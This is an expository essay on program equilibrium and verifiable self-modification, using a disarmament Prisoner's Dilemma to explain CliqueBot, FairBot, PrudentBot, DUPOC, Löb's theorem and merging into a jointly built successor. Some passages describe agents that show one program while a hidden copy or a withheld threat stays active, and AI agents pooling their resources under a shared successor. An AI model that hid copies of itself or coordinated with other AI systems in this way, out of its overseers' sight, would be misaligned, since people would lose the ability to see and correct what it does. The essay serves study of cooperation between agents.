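# Staged, verifiable self-modification between agents that meet only once

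## The problem: two agents with threats and no future together

Staged, verifiable self-modification is a method that could let two agents reach and keep an agreement that nobody else will enforce. Each agent rewrites part of its own decision procedure, lets the other inspect the result, and moves to the next part only after seeing what the other has done. The method belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. It matters most in a one-shot encounter, which may involve several moves but after which the parties never meet again and so cannot reward or punish each other for what happened. Software agents that buy and bargain for their users may make such encounters common. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had AI agents haggle over books with other people's agents, and Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, interprets the success of Muse,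 Meta's personal agent, as a sign that consumers want agents to do their buying.

### Why the promise fails

The agreement at issue is a disarmament, in which each party gives up its threats if the other does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a declaration that, if the other party acts in a certain way, one will do something one would plainly rather not do when the time came. Nobody will believe a man who threatens to blow up the room if the window stays open, unless he has left himself no choice. To work, a threat therefore needs a commitment, which is a binding limit on one's own later choices. An artificial agent's commitment could be a rule in its decision procedure that makes it do specific damage if the other side refuses a specific demand, whatever the consequences.

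In this disarmament example, two agents each start with four units of threat. Each unit an agent keeps raises its own payoff by 1, for example through concessions, and lowers the other agent's by 3, through concessions, precautions and the risk that the threat goes off. An agent that keeps *a* units while the other keeps *b* has a payoff of *a* − 3*b*. If each agent keeps either all of its units or none, the payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's listed first.

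| | Second agent gives up all | Second agent keeps all |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent gives up all** | 0, 0 | −12, 4 |
| **First agent keeps all** | 4, −12 | −8, −8 |

Each unit an agent keeps adds 1 to its payoff, however many the other keeps. Keeping all four units instead of none raises the payoff from −12 to −8 if the other agent stays armed, and from 0 to 4 if it disarms. Keeping everything is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it does better than any alternative whatever the other agent does. Both agents keep everything and get −8 each, although they would get 0 each if both disarmed.

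This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its standard form has four payoffs: the temptation *T* for defecting against a cooperator, the reward *R* for mutual cooperation, the punishment *P* for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating alone. The dilemma requires *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, and here the values are 4, 0, −8 and −12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs, and does not require it to assume that the other is rational.

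The encyclopedia also describes a subclass, the exchange games, in which *S* + *T* = *P* + *R*. For example, two people each own a cap but prefer the other's, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. The disarmament example has the same structure (−12 + 4 = −8 + 0). An agent that gives up its threats loses 4, and the other gains 12. Both would be much better off trading, but neither can be sure the other will deliver.

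Mutual armament is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of one strategy for each player, such that each player's strategy is best for that player given the others' predicted strategies. If both agents expected mutual disarmament, each would do better by staying armed, so mutual disarmament is not an equilibrium. Talking beforehand does not change the payoffs in the table. Schelling observed that moves can provide evidence that talk does not, because a move requires the player to give something up or closes off options.

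Letting one agent go first does not help either. Suppose agent B chooses after seeing what agent A has done. We can solve this by backward induction, which means starting with the last choice and working back. If A has disarmed, B gets 4 by keeping its units and 0 by giving them up. If A has stayed armed, B gets −8 by keeping them and −12 by giving them up. B therefore keeps its units either way, and A can work this out in advance. A would get −12 by disarming and −8 by staying armed, so it stays armed.

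Suppose B had said beforehand that it would disarm if A did and stay armed if A did not. Both would gain if B kept its promise to disarm, and B may even be sincere when making it. But once A has disarmed, it can no longer threaten B, so keeping the promise would lower B's payoff by 4 and gain it nothing. B's statement that it will otherwise stay armed needs no support, because B would do that anyway. Schelling would call it a warning rather than a threat.

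Nash equilibrium alone is too weak a test for cases like this, because it allows strategies to include promises and threats that no one ever has to carry out. Suppose B's strategy is to keep everything unless A gives up all four units, in which case B gives up one. A would then get −9 by disarming fully and −8 by staying armed. So A stays armed, B never has to keep its promise, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, because once A has disarmed, B would do better to keep all four units. Empty threats fail the same test. According to Myerson, Schelling pushed game theorists towards such questions, and Reinhard Selten, a founder of the modern theory of games played over time, noted in 1964 that the cooperative theory of the day had assumed away the problem of commitment.

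### What usually holds a promise up

Most promises hold because the parties may meet again. Suppose the two agents meet again after each round with a fixed probability *p* and choose afresh each time. Each disarms until the other cheats, then stays armed forever. An agent that cheats gains 4 once and loses 8 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so cheating brings no net gain once 8*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 4. A *p* of 1/3 is therefore enough to sustain full disarmament. In a one-shot encounter *p* is zero, so an agent that cheats keeps its gain of 4 and has no later losses.

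A long series of meetings with a known end supports cooperation less than it seems to. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) sets out the argument that ideally rational players would defect in the last round, foresee this in the round before and defect there too, and so on back to the first. The paper stresses that this implies little about ordinary, imperfect players, and an early experiment supports that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, attributed this partly to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He added that their behaviour showed nothing about what would be rational in a single play. Two agents built to calculate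 could hardly count on each other to have the same limitation.

Even if two agents will never meet again, one that will deal with others later can make its promise more credible by putting its reputation with them at risk. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of the 1960 book, notes that this works only if outsiders can see both the pledge and the outcome. Reputation also becomes less useful as the stakes rise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might bind themselves, argues that most agents would behave honestly while little is at stake, whatever they mean to do later, and that the largest contests leave the fewest future dealings to protect, because one side may not survive them. One reader of the essay replied that if low-stakes honesty proved so little, fewer agents would bother to fake it,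 and it would regain some value as evidence. That may be right where there is a record to consult, but two strangers have no such record.

Courts instead change the payoffs of the present encounter. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explained it as the power to make a promise, since nobody lends to a borrower whom no court can reach. In the disarmament example, breaking the promise always gains 4, so a court that reliably took more than 4 from a promise-breaker would solve the problem. But the court would have to observe the breach and find something to seize. Schelling also described a bargain without such help, in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner is willing to swear never to inform on him, and both want the deal, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. Schelling suggested that the prisoner commit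 a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, which would give the kidnapper the means to blackmail him.

### Limiting one's own choices

The prisoner's way out is an instance of a more general idea. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a house might be worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. Saying he will go no higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price leaves him worse off than no sale. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

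When two parties firmly make incompatible threats, the result is disaster, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each does best by holding course while the other swerves, but both crash if neither swerves.

Committing to disarm takes a subtler device than the buyer's bet. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) models the simplest form of commitment, in which a player irreversibly removes some of its own options before play begins, as an army does when it burns its bridges to rule out retreat. If A removes its option of staying armed, B keeps all four units and A gets −12. A needs assurance about B, and a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to, can provide it. Suppose B binds itself to give up its units once A has irrevocably given up its own, and to keep them otherwise. A, moving first, then gets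 0 if it disarms and −8 if it stays armed, so it disarms.

So when the agents move in turn, one conditional commitment by the second mover is enough. Schelling reached this result for his own version of the game, and added that if both must move at once, both must be able to make enforceable promises. Each agent's condition then refers to the other's, which looks circular. Programs that can read each other's code offer a way to resolve this.

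With no court to bind B, B would have to bind itself. It could try to do this through self-modification, which is an agent's change to its own decision procedure or goals, including replacing itself with a successor. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments, in a model of two agents that leaves out reputation. But an agent needs more than the power to edit itself. In Schelling's example, the bet leaves the house buyer's incentive "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed". Making a change voluntarily, making it conspicuous and making it irreversible are separate abilities, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

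Suppose B sincerely rewrites its procedure so that it will disarm if A does, but cannot show A the change. A still has only B's word for it, so A stays armed and the edit achieves nothing. For this reason, DiGiovanni treats making a constraint verifiable, and telling the other agent about it, as part of committing, and allows for a delay before the news arrives. Delay can also leave both agents bound to incompatible commitments. Schelling imagined bargainers whose final offers bind them when signed but travel by post, so each may sign an incompatible offer before the other's letter arrives.

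An agent may also be able to show a change it can still undo. B could display the new procedure, wait for A to disarm, and then restore the old one, leaving A at −12. Even the buyer's bet can be undone. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and there will be no forfeit to collect. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

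People have long been able to commit themselves visibly and irreversibly without much power to change themselves. In the standard example from Chicken, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. But this driver cannot make the commitment conditional, by arranging to swerve if the other driver has bound himself to swerve too. An agent that can edit its own procedure could in principle write that condition in. However, a procedure complex enough to hold such conditions is harder to read than a missing steering wheel, and reading it may not be enough. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent which has made itself fully legible could still have altered something in its surroundings beforehand. For example, B might show A all of its code after leaving a fifth unit of threat with somebody else.

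Two agents that wanted to get from −8 to 0 this way would need to write a program that disarms only for a partner that disarms, modify themselves to run it, and let the other side check that the program it sees is the one that will act. Since no check is likely to be perfect, they might make the change in steps, so that neither risks everything on a single check. Some threats would probably survive, and the agents could try to make those less harmful. They would also have to settle who commits first, and when, or risk binding themselves to incompatible positions. They should test the whole arrangement before relying on it, because an agent that disarms for a partner that does not ends up at −12, four worse than if it had never tried.

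## Writing a program that cooperates only with a cooperator

When two agents commit at the same moment, each would like to make its own disarmament depend on the other's, but such conditions can fail to determine what either agent does. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two retailers who each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's choice, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits.

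Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by letting each commitment respond to the other party's commitment rather than to the resulting action. They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is aggressive against everybody, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive against anyone else. The lawyers know each other's type before they act, so each pair of hiring choices leads to exactly one outcome, and two flexible lawyers cooperate. In 1971, Nigel Howard had tried to let players react directly to each other's actions, which required an infinite hierarchy of reaction rules.

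Software suits this approach well, because a program is a list of instructions and also a text that another program can read.

### Program games and CliqueBot

A program game starts from an ordinary game, called the base game. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action in the base game. If the players submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first player's action is *p*₁(*p*₂), the second player's is *p*₂(*p*₁), and each receives the base game's payoff for that pair of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one while the other's stayed the same. The definition makes sense only if every program halts and outputs an action.

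*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with first showing that mutual cooperation is possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when players submit programs that can read each other's code. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed it again with the same program. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in his paper *Program Equilibrium*, thinking of software agents that act for users on the internet, such as eBay's bidding proxies. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore also discussed players that exchange their code before play, but he still held that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

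Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program that these authors found CliqueBot. In the disarmament example, where cooperating means giving up all four units and defecting means keeping them, its rule is short: if the other program's text is identical to this one, give up everything; otherwise keep everything. (A program can refer to its own text, because programmers know how to write code that reproduces itself.)

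If both agents submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both agents disarm and each gets 0. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot keeps four units and A gets *a* − 12, which is −8 at best. Switching lowers A's payoff by at least 8, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also never gets −12, because it disarms only for a copy of itself, which disarms too.

Keeping everything was strictly dominant in the base game because A's choice could not affect B's. In the program game, B's program takes A's program as input, so A can change what B does by changing its own program.

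CliqueBot is fragile because it compares texts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make it defect. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of an extra space. He also imagined one programmer writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". These programs mean exactly the same thing, but their texts differ, so both agents defect and get −8 each.

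A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer would have to decide beforehand which programs belong on it. Looser checks of the text can be worse than strict ones. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words but defected.

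### Which outcomes programs can sustain

CliqueBot's method of punishing any departure works for many agreements besides full disarmament. In game theory, a "folk theorem" identifies which payoffs equilibria can support. The familiar ones concern repeated games, in which players punish a cheat in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that play only once, showing that program equilibria can support exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational.

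A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies produces it, where each player may randomise independently of the other. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. For player *i*, with *s* standing for strategies and −*i* for the other player, that is

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of max over *s*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

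In the disarmament example, B hurts A most by keeping all four units. A's best response is to keep its own four, so the minmax payoff is −8 for each agent.

Tennenholtz supports a given agreement by having both players submit the same program, which contains each player's part in the agreement and each player's harshest punishment of the other. The program plays its owner's part if the two texts match and its owner's punishment of the other player if they differ, so a player who submits a different program gets at most its minmax payoff. No program equilibrium can give an agent less than −8, since the agent could always submit a program that keeps four units whatever it reads.

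The theorem therefore covers many outcomes besides the one where both get 0. Suppose A keeps two units and B keeps none, so A gets 2 and B gets −6. Both payoffs are above −8, so a pair of programs can sustain this unequal agreement just as well as the equal one.

Kalai and colleagues obtain a similar result with their commitment devices, and their result for two players goes further. For example, two players might each choose whether to fight for a prize or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. When the players randomise separately, the best equal payoff is an average of 3⅛ each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. If one shared coin toss decided who fights, each would average 5.

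The devices produce that toss without an outsider. Each contains a number between 0 and 1. The two devices add their numbers, drop the whole-number part and use the remainder to select the outcome. If one player picks its number at random, the remainder is random whatever the other player picked, so neither can bias the outcome. Devices that randomise this way can support every individually rational payoff that the players could reach by coordinating their randomisation. A player can always choose to play the base game without a commitment.

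### Proving that the other program will disarm

A program that judged the other by its behaviour would be unaffected by differences in spaces and comments. Barasz and colleagues study one such program, FairBot, which disarms if it can prove that the other program will disarm when facing FairBot, and otherwise stays armed. It looks for the proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can express statements about what programs do. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never disarms when facing a program that stays armed, so it never gets −12.

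Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The outcome is much less obvious here, because each disarms only if it finds a proof about the other, which is running the same kind of search. This could seem to lead to an endless regress in which neither search succeeds. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

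The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ". Write □φ for the sentence, in the language of arithmetic, that a proof of φ in PA exists. Then

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, Löb's theorem is that if PA can prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ itself. So PA can prove such a statement only for sentences that it can already prove, even though we normally take any sentence with a proof to be true.

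Now let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot disarms" and *B* the sentence "the second FairBot disarms". The argument has four steps.

1. From the text of the two programs, PA proves □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. If there is a proof that one FairBot disarms, the other will find it and disarm.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" has a proof of each part, so PA proves □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*).
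3. Putting these together, PA proves □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A* ∧ *B*.

So a proof that both disarm exists, both searches find it, and each agent gets 0. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Suppose Ψ had a proof. PA could then prove that Ψ has one, because checking a proof is mechanical, and combining that with Ψ would give a proof of φ. By the theorem's assumption, φ would then be true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that φ holds if Ψ has a proof. That statement is Ψ itself, so Ψ has a proof, and φ follows.

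Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that the other will defect. CUPOD never takes advantage of an opponent that cooperates, but with a long enough search, two CUPODs defect against each other. The same theorem applies with the actions swapped, so both searches find a proof of defection. An agent about to reveal its code would therefore do better to defect by default and cooperate only if it has evidence that the other will cooperate.

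FairBot also disarms for CooperateBot, a program that disarms no matter what it faces. FairBot gets 0 from that meeting, but could have had 4 by staying armed. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the 4. PrudentBot disarms only if it finds two proofs: one that the other program disarms when facing PrudentBot, and one that the other program stays armed when facing DefectBot, a program that never disarms. CooperateBot disarms even for DefectBot, so PrudentBot stays armed against it. PrudentBot still disarms for itself and for FairBot.

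The DefectBot test needs a slightly stronger system, PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Showing that FairBot stays armed against DefectBot requires showing that PA has no proof that DefectBot disarms. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot disarms, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Whether an agent should exploit CooperateBot is open to dispute. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to return the favour by spreading it. The comparison is weaker for an agent that has interests of its own and gave up its threats in good faith, since PrudentBot leaves that agent at −12. But the prospect of meeting PrudentBot gives every agent a reason to make its disarmament conditional.

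### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may have to search forever, because proofs can have any length. Critch and colleagues analyse a version that always stops, called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(*k*) checks whether each text of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the other program will disarm. It disarms if it finds one and stays armed otherwise.

Two copies of DUPOC(*k*) both disarm once *k* is large enough. The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*, and let □*f*(*k*) *p*[*k*] mean that *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, where *f* is increasing and grows at least in proportion to log *k*. If the proof system can prove □*f*(*k*) *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*] for all *k* above some threshold, then it can also prove *p*[*k*] for all *k* above some threshold, possibly a higher one.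 For DUPOC, *p*[*k*] is the statement that DUPOC(*k*) disarms when facing its copy, and *f*(*k*) is *k*.

If the bound is too small, DUPOC stays armed when it could have cooperated, which leaves both agents at −8. CUPOD's failure is worse. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because proving that DefectBot always defects takes more than ten characters. In the disarmament example, that mistake leads to −12.

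Nobody has worked out how large the bound must be in practice. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the question as an open problem. Levine asks mathematicians first to show that a specific proof system meets one of the bounded theorem's technical conditions, and then to derive an explicit threshold from a repaired version of the cooperation argument. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-checked bounded theory of such programs, with explicit conditions wherever an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length. PrudentBot's second proof search causes further difficulty. Barasz and colleagues expected limited versions of all their programs to work, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues still listed a limited PrudentBot as an open problem.

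Searching for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but the theorem does not depend on the order. Critch and colleagues note that if the search begins with the right proof, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could therefore send a suggested proof along with its program, and the other agent would only have to check it.

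A harder problem is that some programs may not lend themselves to proofs at all. DUPOC disarms only if it can verify within its limit that the other agent will cooperate, so it treats a willing partner with tangled code like an enemy. Critch and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive to write readable programs. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, observe that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, and an agent that runs on one cannot simply make its code more readable.

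### Running the other program

An agent can run the other program to find out what it will do, instead of proving it. But if both agents do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by disarming at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain continues beyond *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the process halts with probability 1. It takes 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain disarms without running the other agent's program. Each earlier program copies the choice of the program it ran, so both agents always disarm.

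Now suppose that A submits a program that keeps *a* units. B's program disarms with probability ε and otherwise runs A's program, sees *a* units and keeps the same number. B therefore keeps (1 − ε)*a* units on average, and A's expected payoff is

*a* − 3(1 − ε)*a* = (3ε − 2)*a*.

A would get 0 by disarming, so it gains nothing by keeping threats as long as 3ε − 2 is at most zero, that is, when ε is at most 2/3. The same bound holds for a program that randomises over how many units to keep, with *a* as the average. If ε were 0.8, A would earn 1.6 by keeping all four units, and the arrangement would fail. Oesterheld gives the same limit for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and adds that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε.

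An ε far below 2/3 is safer. Against an agent that never disarms, the ε-grounded FairBot gives up its own threats with probability ε, so its expected payoff is −8 − 4ε. An ε of 0.1 lowers that payoff by 0.4, while an ε of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.04 but requires about 100 runs when the program meets another ε-grounded FairBot.

Cooper and colleagues asked how much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem simulation can recover. Once there are three players, each run of the original program can start two more, so the number of runs can grow faster than the random stops reduce it. If ε, the chance that a run stops, is below ½, the process may never end. They therefore have each program first draw a random number that sets how many levels deep its simulation can go, and then simulate the others only at shallower levels. If all the programs can read the same random sequence, this recovers every outcome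 in the theorem except those that give some player exactly its minmax payoff.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the full theorem fails without shared randomness, using a game in which three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with more than a fair share gets 14, and the other two can stop this only if both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate runs off with probability ¾. Each of the others independently detects this with probability at most ¾, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The cheating pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by running off too, the cheating pirate still averages over 10.6.

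A cleverer simulation cannot solve this problem. A pirate can write her program to cheat only when its simulation happens to reach at least level *t*, and another program can detect this only if its own simulation goes at least one level deeper. Let *t* be the greatest level that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least ¾. To deter her from cheating at that level, pirate 2's program must reach level *t* + 1 with probability at least ¾. But pirate 2 could then cheat at level *t* + 1, and to deter him, pirate 1's program would have to reach level *t* + 2 with probability at least ¾, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

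Two agents that want to disarm can largely ignore this result. The pirates have a problem because the punishment works only if two players carry it out together. Cooper and colleagues show that separate randomness is enough whenever each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. The payoff *a* − 3*b* has that form, so simulation can support any feasible outcome that leaves both agents above −8.

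### Do the different programs work with one another?

Two strangers might well choose different methods, one searching for proofs and the other running simulations. Oesterheld proved that such programs can still cooperate. His result covers DUPOC, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's. Any two of these four cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot makes a small allowance.

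The proof for DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot shows why such different designs cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot disarms, DUPOC disarms. If DUPOC disarms, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either disarms at once or copies DUPOC's action. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot disarms, it does disarm, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

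The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot, so a PrudentBot that required certain defection against DefectBot would not cooperate with FairBot. Oesterheld's PrudentBot therefore requires only that the other program defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε.

In the disarmament example, the programs earn the following payoffs against three kinds of partner if the proof searches are long enough and ε is 0.1.

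| Program | Against itself with one added space | Against an agent that always disarms | Against an agent that never disarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| FairBot | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |

CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the others. All of these results assume that the program an agent reads is the one that will act, and the agent would have to check this separately.

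### Strangers who want different agreements

The most serious objection to program equilibrium as a route to disarmament is that mutual armament is still an equilibrium. If A submits a program that ignores its input and keeps all four units, B can do no better than −8, and can get that by submitting the same program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium in which the players of the base game do not randomise can be reproduced by a pair of programs that ignore each other.

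That part of the objection has a fairly good answer. An agent that expects to meet an armed opponent loses nothing by submitting FairBot, since it gets −8 either way, and it gains 8 if the opponent turns out to be another FairBot. In the divorce example, Kalai and colleagues find that hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than the alternatives and sometimes does better. But their players have only four options. When players can submit any program, no choice is best against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except the one chosen. Barasz and colleagues, who make this point, doubt that such spiteful programs would arise naturally, which seems reasonable for strangers with no reason to single each other out.

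Unequal agreements are harder to dismiss. Suppose A's program keeps two of its four units if B gives up everything, and keeps all four otherwise. B has submitted FairBot, which gives up everything only if A does. Neither condition holds, so both agents stay armed and get −8. Both programs are sensible, and each would have been part of an equilibrium with a suitable partner. If B had known A's program, its best reply would have been to give up everything and get −6. Each agent therefore has a reason to insist on its own terms if it expects the other to adapt.

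The compatibility theorem does not help here because it covers programs that seek the same agreement by different means, while these two agents want different agreements. Barasz and colleagues list this gap among their open problems. They write that in games more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original game into one of coordination or bargaining, but do not show how to resolve it.

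Talking beforehand may solve part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If they couldn't talk first, they would probably pick different contracts, but even a non-binding conversation would probably let them agree on one. Two agents could likewise settle on a program before submitting it, but Oesterheld notes that people may write their programs independently and at different times, without any such conversation. Critch and colleagues rightly argue that ordinary Nash equilibrium faces much the same difficulty, because players need some way to form consistent beliefs about each other before they can be expected to play it, but this doesn't help two strangers choose which program to write.

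In the disarmament example, the two payoffs add up to −2(*a* + *b*), so full disarmament gives the highest total. It also treats the agents alike, so two programmers who had never spoken might both aim for it. The choice would be less clear if one agent held seven units and the other four, or if one could bear the harm more easily. Equal treatment could then mean giving up the same number of units, keeping the same number, or ending with the same payoff. If the two programs required different versions of equal treatment, both agents would keep everything they had.

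## Editing oneself, building a joint successor, and choosing what to reveal

Players in a program game cannot act after they submit their programs, but real agents can. Suppose agent B shows agent A a flawless FairBot and says it has become that program. The old B may still be running on another machine, in control of the four units of threat. B may have saved a copy of its old self and arranged for it to be restored tomorrow. Or the system that runs FairBot may still be able to edit it. In each case A disarms and ends up with −12, because the program it read is not the one that acts.

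### Three ways to become the program

The smallest change B can make is to edit the part of itself that decides what to do with its threats. This edit can be temporary. B could write a short routine that makes this one decision and then hands back control, which would limit B's freedom little more than any other choice. In the disarmament example, the routine has to run only until the units are gone for good. But A must read the exit conditions as carefully as the rest of the routine. If the routine hands back control whenever something unexpected happens, B can escape by arranging a surprise. A also needs to know that the rest of B cannot alter the routine, and checking this requires reading much more of B than the routine itself.

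B could instead write a new program, hand it the four units and step aside, which is also self-modification. The successor could have different goals, including surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what B originally cared about. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argued that an agent always knows the goals of an agent it creates, whereas a stranger's source code proves nothing. The claim about creators is too strong if B trains its successor rather than writing it line by line. Even if B does know its successor's goals, that doesn't help A. And delegation binds only what B hands over, so if the old B survives, it can acquire new threats or use one it held back.

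The agents could also build a single successor together, each watching the work, and then both shut down.

| Route | What it binds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one's own code | The decisions that the edited part controls | The rest of the agent, its copies and any remaining power to edit |
| Delegating to a successor | The resources that the agent hands over | The old agent, unless it shuts down, and anything it held back |
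| Building a successor jointly | Both agents' transferred resources, under one program | Anything that either agent hid before the transfer |

### Building one successor together

The idea of a joint successor comes from Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of those costs, but the owners then bear the continuing cost of managers whose interests differ from theirs. Two AIs could avoid that problem too by creating a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only while it was being built, which Dai thought much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

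*Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates a fuller version, on the forum LessWrong, to July 2009. That version continued an exchange from the forum's discussion of Freaky Fairness, an algorithm for players that can read each other's code. Dai adapted a method from Tim Freeman, in which an agent proves what code it runs by letting the other party watch it build its own replacement. In Dai's version, the two agents share one replacement. They exchange proposals until they agree on a program, build a machine to run it, with each monitoring the construction, then transfer all their resources to the machine and shut down.

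Another participant asked for a model simple enough to program, and Dai replied with a game that has a construction service. Each player sends the service a program. The service builds one machine for each distinct program, so two players who send the same text share one machine. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine. A machine makes the moves of every player that has transferred to it, and the other players make their own.

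In the disarmament example, suppose both agents can send a program *S* that gives up all eight units if both agents have transferred to its machine, and keeps the one agent's four units if only one has. Suppose also that B sends *S* and transfers. If A does the same, both get 0. If A sends *S* but doesn't transfer its resources, the machine keeps B's four units, and A gets at most −8. If A sends a different program, the service builds two machines, and the one running *S* holds only B's units and keeps them, so A again gets at most −8. Any departure leaves A at least 8 worse off, and the same is true of B, so both agents sending *S* and transferring is an equilibrium.

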